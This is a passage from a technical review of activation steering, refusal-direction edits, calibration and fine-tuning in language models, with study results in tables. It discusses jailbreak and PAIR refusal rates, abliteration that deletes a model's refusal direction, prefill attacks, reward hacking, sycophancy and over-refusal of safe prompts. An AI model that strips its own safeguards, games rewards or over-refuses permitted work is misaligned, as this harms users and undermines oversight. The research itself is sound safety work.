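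The way CAST sets its threshold could explain this. In three of Lee and colleagues' seven models, the best rule was for the detector to fire when the similarity was below the threshold. A prompt unlike the labelled data could then set off the detector simply because its similarity to c was low. Sheng and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, and a threshold chosen with some mathematics among the harmless examples might have worked. O'Brien and colleagues' gate, which used a separate classifier, left arithmetic scores intact.

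Another option is to train the gate together with the edit. *Steering to Say No* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that take both images and text, to make them refuse questions outside a chosen set of subjects. The training penalises any change to the activations of permitted questions and any opening of the gate for them. These penalties cut the edited model's refusals of permitted questions from 97.0% to 0.5%, while it refused 95.0% of the other questions with or without them. But harmful requests would probably be harder to separate from harmless ones than biology is from other school subjects, because a shopkeeper and a shoplifter can ask similar questions about theft.

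### Avoiding the directions that harmless prompts use

AlphaSteer, Sheng and colleagues' own method, has no detector. It adds a vector computed from the activation itself, which should be close to zero for harmless prompts and close to a refusal vector r for harmful ones:

x = h + λ D P h.

Here λ is the strength, and P and D are matrices that the developer computes in two steps:

1. Collect the activations of many harmless prompts and find the directions along which they have almost no component. P keeps only the part of an activation that lies along these directions.
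2. Collect the activations of harmful prompts and choose D so that D P h is as close as possible to r for each of them, with a penalty on large values.

If harmless activations have no component along the chosen directions, then P h = 0 and the edit leaves them unchanged. The set of such directions is called a null space. Real activations vary at least slightly in every direction, so Sheng and colleagues use the 60% of directions with the least variation as an approximate null space.

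Suppose activations have two entries, and the second is near 0 for harmless prompts and near 2 for harmful ones. P then keeps only the second entry, and D multiplies it by r/2. At λ = 1, a harmful activation of (4, 2) receives all of r, a harmless one of (5, 0) receives nothing, and a borderline but harmless one of (5, 0.5) receives a quarter of r. Errors therefore grow gradually with the second entry, whereas CAST applies either the full edit or none.

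Sheng and colleagues measured refusal rates on seven kinds of jailbreak and on XSTest's safe prompts. Surgical, an older method, takes the refusal vector, subtracts a component linked to false refusals, and adds the result to every prompt. The figures are percentages, and for safe prompts they are 100 minus the reported compliance rate.

| Edit | Llama-3.1-8B: jailbreaks refused | Safe XSTest refused | GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B: jailbreaks refused | Safe XSTest refused | GSM8K |
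|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0 | 7.6 | 81 | 20.6 | 2.8 | 96 |
| Refusal vector, always on | 100.0 | 96.0 | 65 | 100.0 | 28.4 | 1 |
| Surgical | 82.8 | 38.0 | 80 | 80.3 | 28.0 | 66 |
| CAST | 80.6 | 10.0 | 0 | 67.3 | 6.4 | 0 |
| AlphaSteer | 91.9 | 8.8 | 84 | 97.3 | 4.4 | 95 |

AlphaSteer had the best balance between refusing jailbreaks and answering safe prompts in both models. In Gemma-2-9B, it raised the refusal rate from 24.7% to 98.2% on jailbreaks, but only from 18.0% to 20.8% on safe prompts.

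The always-on refusal vector shows why over-refusal and lost capability need separate tests. With the vector applied, Llama refused nearly every safe XSTest prompt but still solved most of the arithmetic problems. Qwen, with the same vector applied, complied with most of the safe prompts but solved almost none of the arithmetic problems.

Other researchers have had less success with AlphaSteer. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) introduces a method that sets the strength of the edit separately for each token, and reports that it preserved MMLU accuracy better than AlphaSteer in three models. AlphaSteer's losses were largest in Qwen2.5-7B, where Sheng and colleagues had found almost none. Lowet and Kurzeja found no consistent improvement from AlphaSteer over adding a refusal direction. AlphaSteer's results may depend heavily on how carefully a developer tunes it.

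They may also depend on which harmless prompts the developer collects, because P protects only the directions that those prompts use. If the collection contains no medical questions, for example, the activations for such questions could have a large component along the unprotected directions, and the edit would push the model towards refusing them.

### Edits that lower false refusals

Some edits aim to make a model refuse less. *Single Feature Tips the Balance* sorts SAE features by whether they accompany harmful compliance, safe compliance or refusal. It reports that changing a single feature reduced over-refusal while preserving safety and general capability, and worked better than earlier edits along ordinary directions. This is encouraging because O'Brien and colleagues caused damage by changing a single feature, though they were pushing the model towards refusal.

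Surgical's correction for false refusals had mixed results. In Llama, it cut refusals of safe prompts from 96.0% with the uncorrected vector to 38.0%, but it made almost no difference in Qwen. Gemma-2-9B refused fewer safe prompts with the correction than with no edit (12.4% against 18.0%), but Surgical stopped far fewer jailbreaks in that model than AlphaSteer did.

Reducing refusals can also accidentally remove a model's defences. Lowet and Kurzeja tested the add-ons trained on the careful-work handbook by themselves, without subtracting them from anything. In two runs of the ReLU version, refusals on OR-Bench-Hard fell by 46 and 50 points, but the success rate of PAIR, the attack that keeps rewriting a request until the model complies, rose from 44% to nearly 100%.

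## Effects on calibration

A model that answers a harmless request can still mislead the user about how likely its answer is to be right, and an edit to the model's activations can cause this without changing any of its answers.

### Three kinds of confidence

The word "confidence" covers three different things:

- Answer probability is the probability that the model assigns to its answer. On a multiple-choice question, researchers usually take the probabilities of the option letters and rescale them to add up to 1.
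- Stated confidence is the number the model writes when someone asks how sure it is.
- Hedging is the wording of the answer, such as "might be" instead of "is", or "I don't know".

Different ways of measuring a model's confidence can give different results. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave Qwen3-4B short puzzles, for example about a pencil hidden in one of three boxes. When the clues didn't settle which of two boxes held the pencil, the model should have been unsure. It wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it completed a sentence, 27% when it could reply "I don't know", and 80% when it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5.

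Which kind of confidence is best calibrated depends on the task. Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, found in early tests that answer probabilities were consistently better calibrated than stated numbers. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found the reverse on mathematics problems without answer options. A result for one kind of confidence may therefore not hold for another.

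### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

To compute expected calibration error (ECE), a researcher sorts answers into bins by confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%. In each bin, the error is the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that are right. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

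where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total.

The Brier score is the average of (c − y)² over all answers, where c is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both measures. Some studies instead add up the squared errors over every answer option, so Brier scores from different studies aren't always comparable.

Suppose a model answers 20 questions and gets 15 right. In the first row of the table, it is 90% confident in ten answers, of which nine are right, and 60% confident in the other ten, of which six are right. The other rows show how two edits might change its confidence.

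| Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on ten answers, 60% on ten | 75% | 0 | 0.165 |
| 95% on every answer | 75% | 0.20 | 0.228 |
| 75% on every answer | 75% | 0 | 0.188 |

The edit in the second row makes the model overconfident, and both measures get worse. In the third row, ECE is still perfect, but a user can no longer tell reliable answers from doubtful ones. This loss shows up only in the Brier score, as one would expect from an edit that erases differences between tokens.

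### How confidence can change when the answer doesn't

A model computes a score for each possible next token, then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores. If four options have scores of 3, 1, 0 and 0, the top option gets a probability of 81%. Multiplying every score by 1.25 raises this to 89%, and halving every score lowers it to 55%, but the same option ranks first in each case.

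The final normalisation step divides the last vector by its length, so a component with no direct effect on the scores can still shrink them all by making the vector longer. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) identifies neurons that work this way in GPT-2 and other model families. Suppose such neurons contribute a component of length 9, perpendicular to the rest of the vector, which has length 12. The total length is then 15. Removing the component reduces the length to 12 and multiplies every score by 15/12 = 1.25, so the model becomes more confident in the same answer.

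In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) disabled this mechanism in GPT-2 models by replacing the division by each vector's own length with division by a constant. They did this one module at a time and fine-tuned the model to adapt. In GPT-2 Medium, the confidence neurons stopped having any measurable effect, and ECE rose from 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the first figure as 0.0019, but its confidence interval runs from 0.018 to 0.020.) The model predicted web text almost as well, with a cross-entropy of 2.76, compared with 2.74 for a version fine-tuned without changing the normalisation. The confidence neurons also weakened in that version, so fine-tuning may account for some of the lost calibration.

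Their largest model, GPT-2 XL, had a rarer but more extreme problem with overconfidence, which affected only a handful of sequences. Its average cross-entropy on The Pile, a varied collection of text, rose from 2.4 to 130, while the median rose only from 1.01 to 1.09. When Baroni and colleagues excluded text with tokens that never appeared in the fine-tuning data, such as control characters, the average returned to normal.

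Very strong steering has a different effect, which *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives mathematically. As the added vector grows, it dominates the activation, and normalisation discards the activation's length. The model ends up giving the same probabilities whatever the prompt, so its confidence contains no information about the question. Phi-3 Mini's preference for the letter C under a high feature clamp may be a milder version of this effect.

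An edit can also remove the part of the activation that makes a model hedge. Mazzaccara and colleagues found 20 features in Qwen3-4B that push it towards words like "might" and "could". The features came from transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but reproduce an MLP's output instead of reconstructing an activation. On puzzles where the model had hedged correctly, the researchers multiplied the values of these features by a constant below 1.

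| Multiplier | Correct hedging |
|---|---|
| Random features suppressed instead | 99% |
| 0.75 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 39% |
| 0.25 | 16% |
| 0 | 0% |

Suppressing the 20 features most specific to certainty had no effect on the model's responses to puzzles with a definite answer. Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that the model is assertive by default and hedges only when a small group of features overrides this. If this is true of other models, accidental damage is more likely to make a model sound too sure than too doubtful. The evidence so far comes from one small model answering one type of puzzle without written reasoning.

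They also tripled the 20 features on puzzles where the model had wrongly expressed certainty. This corrected 32 of the 34 sentence completions and 30 of the 82 cases where the model should have replied "I don't know", but only 1 of the 241 numerical ratings. In the rating cases, the model gave the top rating an average probability of 95%, which was too high for the edit to overturn. A developer who checked only the ratings would have concluded that the edit had almost no effect.

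### Reducing inflated confidence

In April 2026, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that make its stated confidence too high. They tested Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU and two sets of factual questions without answer options, PopQA and NQOpen. The model answered each question, then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. They found the overconfidence direction in four steps:

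1. They took wrong answers and replaced each one in the transcript with the correct answer, leaving the rest unchanged.
2. They kept the cases in which the model had been confident and the replacement sharply reduced its preference for high numbers (70 to 99) over low ones (0 to 30).
3. Using gradients, they identified the ten attention heads and MLPs that contributed most to this preference.
4. For each of the ten, they averaged its output over the original transcripts and subtracted its average over the altered ones.

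Inserting the correct answer lowered the model's confidence. In Qwen on PopQA, inserting a plausible wrong answer or an unrelated phrase lowered it about as much. The direction therefore seems to reflect whether the answer is the one the model originally gave rather than whether it is true.

Zhao and colleagues then compared a soft edit, steering, with a hard one, mean ablation. Steering subtracts a multiple of the direction from each component's output. Mean ablation replaces the whole output with its average over the altered transcripts, so the output is the same for every question. Both edits act only when the model is about to write its confidence, so its answers and accuracy don't change. The table gives ECE.

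| Model and test | No edit | Mean ablation | Steering at 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, PopQA | 0.492 | 0.295 | 0.245 | 0.166 | 0.111 | 0.145 | 0.167 | 0.170 |
| Qwen, MMLU | 0.281 | 0.261 | 0.250 | 0.230 | 0.196 | 0.188 | 0.197 | 0.217 |
| Qwen, NQOpen | 0.551 | 0.374 | 0.295 | 0.201 | 0.141 | 0.103 | 0.142 | 0.201 |
| Llama, PopQA | 0.570 | 0.018 | 0.338 | 0.196 | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.027 | 0.031 |
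| Llama, MMLU | 0.171 | 0.166 | 0.112 | 0.104 | 0.095 | 0.087 | 0.079 | 0.074 |
| Llama, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.318 | 0.233 | 0.145 | 0.088 | 0.091 | 0.089 |

In five of the six rows, steering worked best at a strength of 0.5 or 0.6, and stronger steering brought no further improvement or made calibration worse. In the sixth, Llama on MMLU, calibration was still improving at 0.8. Zhao and colleagues suggest that strong steering disrupts other computations needed to estimate confidence, or that an average direction fits individual questions poorly. Strong steering may also lower an overconfident model's confidence scores too far.

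Mean ablation was much less predictable. It nearly eliminated Llama's calibration error on PopQA but hardly changed it on MMLU. In the larger Qwen2.5-7B, it reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.647 to 0.155 on PopQA but only from 0.626 to 0.615 on NQOpen. Steering at 0.6 reduced the same model's ECE on NQOpen to 0.109.

Mean ablation had its best result on PopQA, where it gave Llama an ECE of 0.018 and a Brier score of 0.161. Steering at 0.5 gave a higher ECE of 0.063 but a better Brier score of 0.146. Accuracy was the same in both cases, so Llama's confidence scores must have been worse at separating right answers from wrong ones after mean ablation than after steering at 0.5. Steering at 0.6 also had a Brier score of 0.161, so a strong enough soft edit can reduce this separation too.

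A developer who only wants better-calibrated confidence scores doesn't need to edit activations. Platt scaling uses labelled examples to fit an S-shaped curve that converts a model's stated confidence into a probability of being right. It achieved a lower ECE than the best steering in all four comparisons that Zhao and colleagues made, for example 0.016 against 0.103 for Qwen on NQOpen. The steering results matter more as a warning that edits made for other purposes might also change calibration, since editing ten components can change ECE by half a point on a scale from 0 to 1 while every answer stays the same.

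### Refusal removal and 21,600 predictions

Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, tested deleting the refusal direction from a model's weights, popularly called abliteration. This edit isn't aimed at confidence, and it usually has little effect on the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Fafuła compared the official versions of Gemma-4-26B-A4B and Qwen3-30B-A3B each with an abliterated version, both from a single publisher.

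Each model played the research director of an investment fund. It read analysts' reports and a debate, predicted whether a share price would rise or fall over the next week, gave its confidence from 0 to 1, and wrote one sentence criticizing its own decision. The test covered 60 Warsaw companies and 18 weeks, with five repeats, for a total of 5,400 predictions per model and 21,600 overall. The original models never refused, so any difference between the two versions of a model was a side effect.

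| Measure | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Change in share of predictions that the price would rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Change in average stated confidence | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Uncertainty words per 100 words of self-criticism | 3.68 to 2.73 | 3.46 to 1.29 |
| Words such as "although" per 100 words | 0.79 to 2.18 | 1.29 to 2.28 |

After abliteration, both models became more optimistic and used fewer words expressing uncertainty, but their stated confidence moved in opposite directions. All of these changes were statistically significant, but only the increase in optimism confirmed a hypothesis Fafuła had preregistered. Another hypothesis, that abliteration would reduce the share of predictions with a confidence of 0.45 or less, failed because almost no predictions had confidence that low to begin with. The drop in uncertainty words is an exploratory result because Fafuła fixed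 the word list after collecting the data.

Gemma's average confidence fell only slightly, but the share of its predictions with a confidence of 0.60 or less rose from 16% to 30%. Its decisions didn't become less consistent. In all four models, the five repeats agreed in 91–95% of cases.

Fafuła didn't calculate calibration error, but the results allow a rough estimate for Qwen. No model predicted prices better than a coin flip, and almost all of Qwen's confidence ratings were above 0.60 before the edit. Raising its average confidence by 0.109 without improving accuracy would have increased its expected calibration error by about that much. Gemma's calibration may have improved very slightly.

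This is good evidence that removing refusal can change confidence, and that the change in one model doesn't predict the change in another. The evidence that the refusal direction itself is responsible is weaker, because the publisher hasn't fully disclosed its procedure and none of the four models had a random direction removed for comparison.

### Using what the activations reveal about correctness

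A model's activations often contain a better estimate of its chance of being right than its stated confidence does. Miao and Ungar trained a linear probe to predict, from the activation at the end of the prompt, how often a model would solve a problem in 50 attempts. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated at 0.80 with the actual success rate. They trained another probe to predict stated confidence, and the cosine between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer. This could explain why the model's stated confidence is so weakly related to its accuracy.

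Adding a multiple of a confidence direction changed the model's stated confidence predictably. In Mistral-7B, it moved the average on mathematics problems from 65 down to 23 or up to 99. A single steering strength can't calibrate every answer, because some are overconfident and others underconfident. Miao and Ungar therefore used the accuracy probe to set a target confidence for each question and chose the strength that would produce it. ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral-7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen2.5-7B. Since steering only makes the model output the probe's estimate, giving users that estimate directly might work just as well.

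The model was steered only while it rated its confidence, and it solved the problem in a separate run. When it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same answer, stronger steering of its confidence also lowered its accuracy. This matters for activation caps because they usually stay on throughout an answer.

*Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (Miao, Cho and Ungar, 2026) avoids the problem by leaving the activations unchanged. For each option in a multiple-choice question, CORAL reads the activations at one layer. A small network then predicts how much the option's probability would have to change to reach its ideal value, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. CORAL shifts these predictions so that they sum to zero and adds the resulting corrections to the probabilities. If the options have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 and the corrections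 are −0.2, +0.2, 0 and 0, the second option becomes the answer with a probability of 0.5.

On MMLU, CORAL raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 61.3% to 64.2% and reduced its ECE from 0.185 to 0.033. On RACE, a reading test, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 74.9%, but ECE hardly changed because it was already low. Averaged across three models, CORAL raised accuracy by 10% and lowered ECE by 50% in relative terms. It also worked on four benchmarks not used in training. But it needs labelled questions and a fixed list of options, so it doesn't yet apply to ordinary conversation.

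In the same experiments, inference-time intervention seems to have damaged calibration without affecting accuracy. This method adds fixed vectors to the outputs of selected attention heads to make answers more truthful. On RACE, it changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points for both Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, but ECE rose from 0.032 to 0.120 for Mistral-7B and from 0.044 to 0.166 for DeepSeek-7B. However, the Brier scores improved slightly, which is possible only if confidence also became much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The comparison is worth repeating before anyone relies on it.

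Miao and colleagues removed 300 SAE features one at a time and found an average change in ECE of only about 0.0001. This is consistent with the collapse of hedging in Qwen3-4B, because that edit suppressed 20 features together, all chosen for their effect on the model's wording.

Ambiguous questions are another possible source of a confidence direction. Nikas and colleagues subtracted the average activation over clear sentences from the average over ambiguous versions of the same sentences. Adding this difference to the model's activations improved calibration on MMLU and TruthfulQA only sporadically, although the model mentioned ambiguity more readily when commenting on a question.

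### Caps and norm limits

No one appears to have published measurements of a language model's calibration under a norm cap or a cap along a direction. Lu and colleagues chose their floor on the Assistant Axis based on its effects on capability and harmful answers, neither of which measures whether the model's confidence still matched its accuracy.

The GPT-2 experiments show that activation length can affect confidence, but they fixed the number used in normalisation and didn't limit the length itself. The effect of a norm cap would probably depend on where it is applied. A cap after the last layer would change almost nothing, while one just before the last MLP would give that MLP's confidence neurons more weight relative to the rest of the residual stream, which could make the model less confident.

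The closest direct evidence on clipping comes from image classifiers. In *Feature Clipping for Uncertainty Calibration*, Tao, Dong and Xu (2024) found that some values near the network's output were much larger for confident mistakes than for confident correct answers. They clipped every value at a threshold, which lowered the network's confidence in both cases, but much more for the mistakes. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.043 to 0.011 for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, and from 0.037 to 0.017 for another on ImageNet.

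A safety cap on a chat model is unlikely to improve calibration as Tao and colleagues' method did. They chose their threshold to make the predicted probabilities as accurate as possible on held-out images, whereas a developer chooses a safety cap's threshold to prevent harmful answers. The method also relies on large values being a sign of overconfident mistakes, which a language model's massive activations are not.

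## Steering, clamping and fine-tuning compared

Capping, clamping and retraining can all reduce a model's harmful answers, but each can also damage the model's other behavior. To choose among them, a developer needs to know how much damage each does for the same reduction in harmful answers.

### The equal-harm rule

To compare two methods fairly, a developer applies each to the same model and tests it on the same attacks. H(s) is the share of attacks that still get a harmful answer when a method has strength s, and C(s) measures the method's unwanted side effects, such as points lost on a benchmark. The developer chooses a target h, finds the strength at which each method reaches H(s) = h, and compares C(s) at those two strengths.

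Comparing methods at their default strengths can reverse their ranking. Suppose 60% of attacks succeed against an unedited model, and two methods give these results.

| Strength | A: attacks that succeed | A: points lost | B: attacks that succeed | B: points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50% | 1 | 40% | 1 |
| Medium | 40% | 3 | 30% | 2 |
| Strong | 30% | 6 | 20% | 5 |

A loses 3 points and B loses 1 when each is set to bring successful attacks down to 40%. At 30%, A loses 6 points and B loses 2. A still looks gentler if developers normally use A at its weak setting and B at its strong one, because A then loses 1 point and B loses 5.

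Real curves may cross, so that one method does less damage to the model for a small reduction in harm and the other does less for a large one. A method may also lower mathematics scores less but cause more refusals of harmless requests, so the ranking depends on how much the developer cares about each. What replaces the harmful answers also matters. When Ding and colleagues tested an older kind of feature steering, most of its apparent safety gain came from degenerate text.

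Few studies meet this standard. Meek and colleagues came close in their reward-hacking experiments, where the model solved almost the same number of ordinary tasks with a ceiling as with an addition when each left the hacking rate at 3%. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) reports severe trade-offs for steering with SAE features, but it did not vary the steering strength and notes that weaker steering might preserve accuracy better.

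### How fine-tuning differs

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples, which changes its weights. Many of the model's internal steps turn an incoming vector h into Wh + b, where the matrix W and the vector b are weights. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu et al., 2026) describes steering and fine-tuning as changes to this formula. In the table, m is the strength of the change.

| Method | What it adds to the output |
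|---|---|
| Additive steering | m v |
| LoRA | m BA h |
| Fine-tuning the weights directly | m (ΔW h + Δb) |

B and A are narrow matrices, so a LoRA has far fewer numbers to train than a full matrix ΔW. The smallest LoRA has rank 1 and adds m (a·h) v, where a and v are learned vectors. If a·h is 3 for a harmful request and 0.1 for a harmless one, the LoRA moves the harmful request's activation 30 times as far. Additive steering would move both by the same amount. Direction removal also has this rank-1 form when it acts on the activation itself, with a = −v and m = 1, but it has not been trained to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

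Ordinary fine-tuning changes many layers at once, so the model can learn more complicated conditions for when to behave differently. This freedom is also a risk, because training adjusts the model's answers to the training examples without directly constraining its answers to anything else.

Fine-tuning is easy to undo completely if the developer has kept the old weights or can detach the LoRA. Removing one side effect while keeping the benefits is much harder, because no single number controls that side effect. Further training may only hide it. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) reports that when developers write a steering edit into the weights, the edit persists through routine fine-tuning, even in runs where the model's behaviour returns to normal. A behavioural test could therefore miss the edit.

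Despite these differences, the trade-off looks similar for all three methods. Xu and colleagues gave Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B pairs of possible answers to the same prompt, one expressing a target concept and one expressing its opposite. They measured two quantities:

- Preference is log(P₁/P₂), where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities of the answer with the concept and the answer with its opposite.
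- Utility is log(u/(1 − u)), where u = P₁ + P₂. It falls when the model starts to favour irrelevant or incoherent text over both answers.

Suppose the probabilities are 0.30 and 0.10 before an edit and 0.18 and 0.02 after it. Preference rises from 1.10 to 2.20, but utility falls from −0.41 to −1.39. In the experiments, preference first rose roughly in proportion to the strength of the edit and then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell as the strength grew in either direction. Xu and colleagues attribute this to large changes pushing activations out of the region that they normally occupy and that later layers can interpret.

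The experiment trained only one type of weight matrix, inside the MLP, so full fine-tuning may behave differently. But it shows how to apply the equal-harm rule to fine-tuning. A developer can multiply a trained weight change by different values of m and draw a curve, as for steering.

### Putting a topic into an answer

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering, prompting and fine-tuning on the same task. Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B had to work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their answers to ordinary instructions. The comparison covered 500 concepts, with 144 training examples for each. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency.

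The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three scores. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 3/(1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5, and a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Prompt written by another language model | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, which trains small edits to activations | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (Gemma-2-2B only, 20 concepts) | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.615 |
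| ReFT-r1, steering along a trained direction | 0.543 |
| Steering along a difference of averages | 0.239 |
| Adding an SAE feature's direction | 0.165 |
| Raising an SAE feature to a floor | 0.090 |
| Clamping an SAE feature | 0.088 |

Full fine-tuning is closer to prompting than the table suggests, because prompting averaged only 0.715 on the smaller model. LoReFT outscored LoRA without changing the weights, so training matters more here than whether a method changes weights or activations.

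Adding an SAE feature's direction scored nearly twice as high as clamping the feature, although each method was tested at 14 strengths. Setting a floor did no better than clamping, even though a floor changes only the tokens where the feature is below the minimum. SAE features are inactive on most tokens, so a high floor changes nearly as many tokens as a clamp does. Clamping trailed addition by less in Gemma-2-9B, where it scored 0.126 and 0.120 at the two layers tested, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 for addition.

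A direction that is good for detecting a concept can be poor for producing it. A linear probe was among the best detectors in the study, but steering along the probe's direction scored only 0.098.

The choice of features may explain much of the SAEs' poor performance. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, selected and labelled features with a supervised method and brought SAE steering close to LoRA's performance on the same benchmark. They didn't use this method for clamping in their main comparison, so addition may or may not still outperform clamping when the features are better.

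The benchmark uses the strength with the best overall score for each steering method, rather than following the equal-harm rule. That score combines the intended effect with two of the side effects. The benchmark also measures how well a method adds a harmless topic, which may be a poor guide to how well it blocks a dangerous one.

### Prompting, LoRA and steering on a wider set of side effects

In October 2026, Yang, Jiang and colleagues compared 23 methods in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, using a similar task and the same two Gemma models. They averaged eleven side effects with equal weight, including lower scores on MMLU and mathematics and refusals of harmless requests. They also plotted side effects against concept expression for each adjustable method.

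No steering method expressed the concept more strongly than a well-written prompt without also causing more side effects. Directions computed without training generally had worse trade-offs than learned ones. The average weights all changes equally, so a developer relying on it could miss a large rise in over-refusal among ten small changes.

The next table gives results for Gemma-2-2B on English instructions, measured as changes on scales from 0 to 2. RePS learns a steering vector from preferred and rejected answers. A-PSR learns a direction at every layer and a gate that sets the steering strength for each token.

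| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Full fine-tuning (13 concepts) | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| RePS | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| Steering along a difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Prompting and RePS had nearly the same effect on concept expression, so their losses can be roughly compared under the equal-harm rule (with concept expression in place of harm). RePS lost more than four times as much relevance as prompting. LoRA had a larger effect than RePS and lost less on both measures. But A-PSR did better than full fine-tuning on concept expression and both measures of loss, so neither fine-tuning nor steering always does less damage. The comparison with full fine-tuning is rough because it covers 13 concepts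 instead of 50.

The comparison includes LoRA, full fine-tuning and prompting at only one strength each. A weaker LoRA might have matched the prompt's effect with smaller side effects, which could be tested with Xu and colleagues' scaling method.

The side effects also depended on language. When Yang and colleagues gave the same models instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the target concept usually appeared about as strongly as in English. But relevance fell more than in English for 11 of the 13 methods, including LoRA, whose loss of relevance rose from 0.30 to 0.47. Settings with equal effects and side effects in English may therefore differ in other languages.

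### Steering during training

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. These are directions in a model's activations for character traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up). A developer can suppress an unwanted trait either by subtracting its vector while the model is running, or by steering the model with the vector during fine-tuning and removing the steering afterwards.

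Preventative steering adds the direction of an unwanted trait, v, to the model's activations during training. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this spares the model from having to learn the trait in order to fit the training examples. Suppose fitting the examples requires a projection of 5 along v, and the model starts at 0. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they supply all 5. If the developer adds 4 during training, the weights need to supply only 1, so the projection is 1 once the developer removes the vector.

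Chen and Arditi recommended preventative steering because it preserved MMLU accuracy. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues tested in November 2026 whether it also left refusals unchanged. They fine-tuned three models on examples of sycophancy or hallucination, with preventative steering at strengths from 0 to 3. Within each series of strengths, MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points, and the text stayed coherent.

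Refusals changed much more. The table shows the results of training on hallucination examples. HarmBench is a collection of harmful requests, and the last column shows how strongly the trait remained.

| Model | HarmBench success, no steering | HarmBench success, strength 3 | Hallucination score, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
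| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

The steering affected refusals of harmful requests far more than it affected hallucination, and neither MMLU nor the coherence score showed this. The change was an improvement on HarmBench, but Tang and colleagues used only the unsafe questions from XSTest, so the models may simply have refused more requests of every kind, including safe ones.

Part of the improvement probably came from reversing damage done by the fine-tuning. Without steering, Llama gave harmful answers to 8% of HarmBench requests after training on sycophancy examples and 61% after training on hallucination examples. Neither set of examples was meant to teach the model to help with dangerous requests.

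For sycophancy, steering had smaller effects, and their direction varied between tests. In Llama, HarmBench success rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance with unsafe XSTest questions fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. In Qwen2.5-14B, HarmBench success began and ended at 48%, but unsafe XSTest compliance rose from 42% to 59%. Each setting had only one training run, so small changes could be noise.

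These results don't show whether steering during training is better than steering at run time. Run-time steering brought both traits below 6% in every model, but Tang and colleagues applied it to the original models, where the traits scored only 4–34%. Preventative steering started from models that had learned the traits and scored 89–100%, and it never brought them as low. The study also measured MMLU only for preventative steering.

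Run-time steering kept coherence scores above 89%, except when Llama was steered against hallucination, where coherence fell to 40% at strength 3. A fair comparison would apply both methods to the same fine-tuned model and match how much of the trait remained. It might also need higher strengths, since preventative steering, a baseline in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), worked better at strength 5 than at strength 1.

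### Training a model to tolerate steering

Another combination is to train the model first and steer it later. *Steering Without Side Effects* (Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2024) proposed KL-then-steer (KTS), which trains a model to answer ordinary requests as usual even while a steering vector is active.

The method uses Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For probabilities p and q over the possible next tokens, it is the sum of p log(p/q). If a steered model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and the original model gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.22. Training minimises the average of

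KL(steered model in training ‖ original model without steering)

over ordinary requests and many steering vectors of random strength.

Steering still worked on jailbreaks after this training, probably because the training requests contained nothing like them. The training could have taught the model to ignore steering altogether. The table shows results for Llama-2-7b-chat. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the opening of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. MT-Bench scores conversation quality from 1 to 10.

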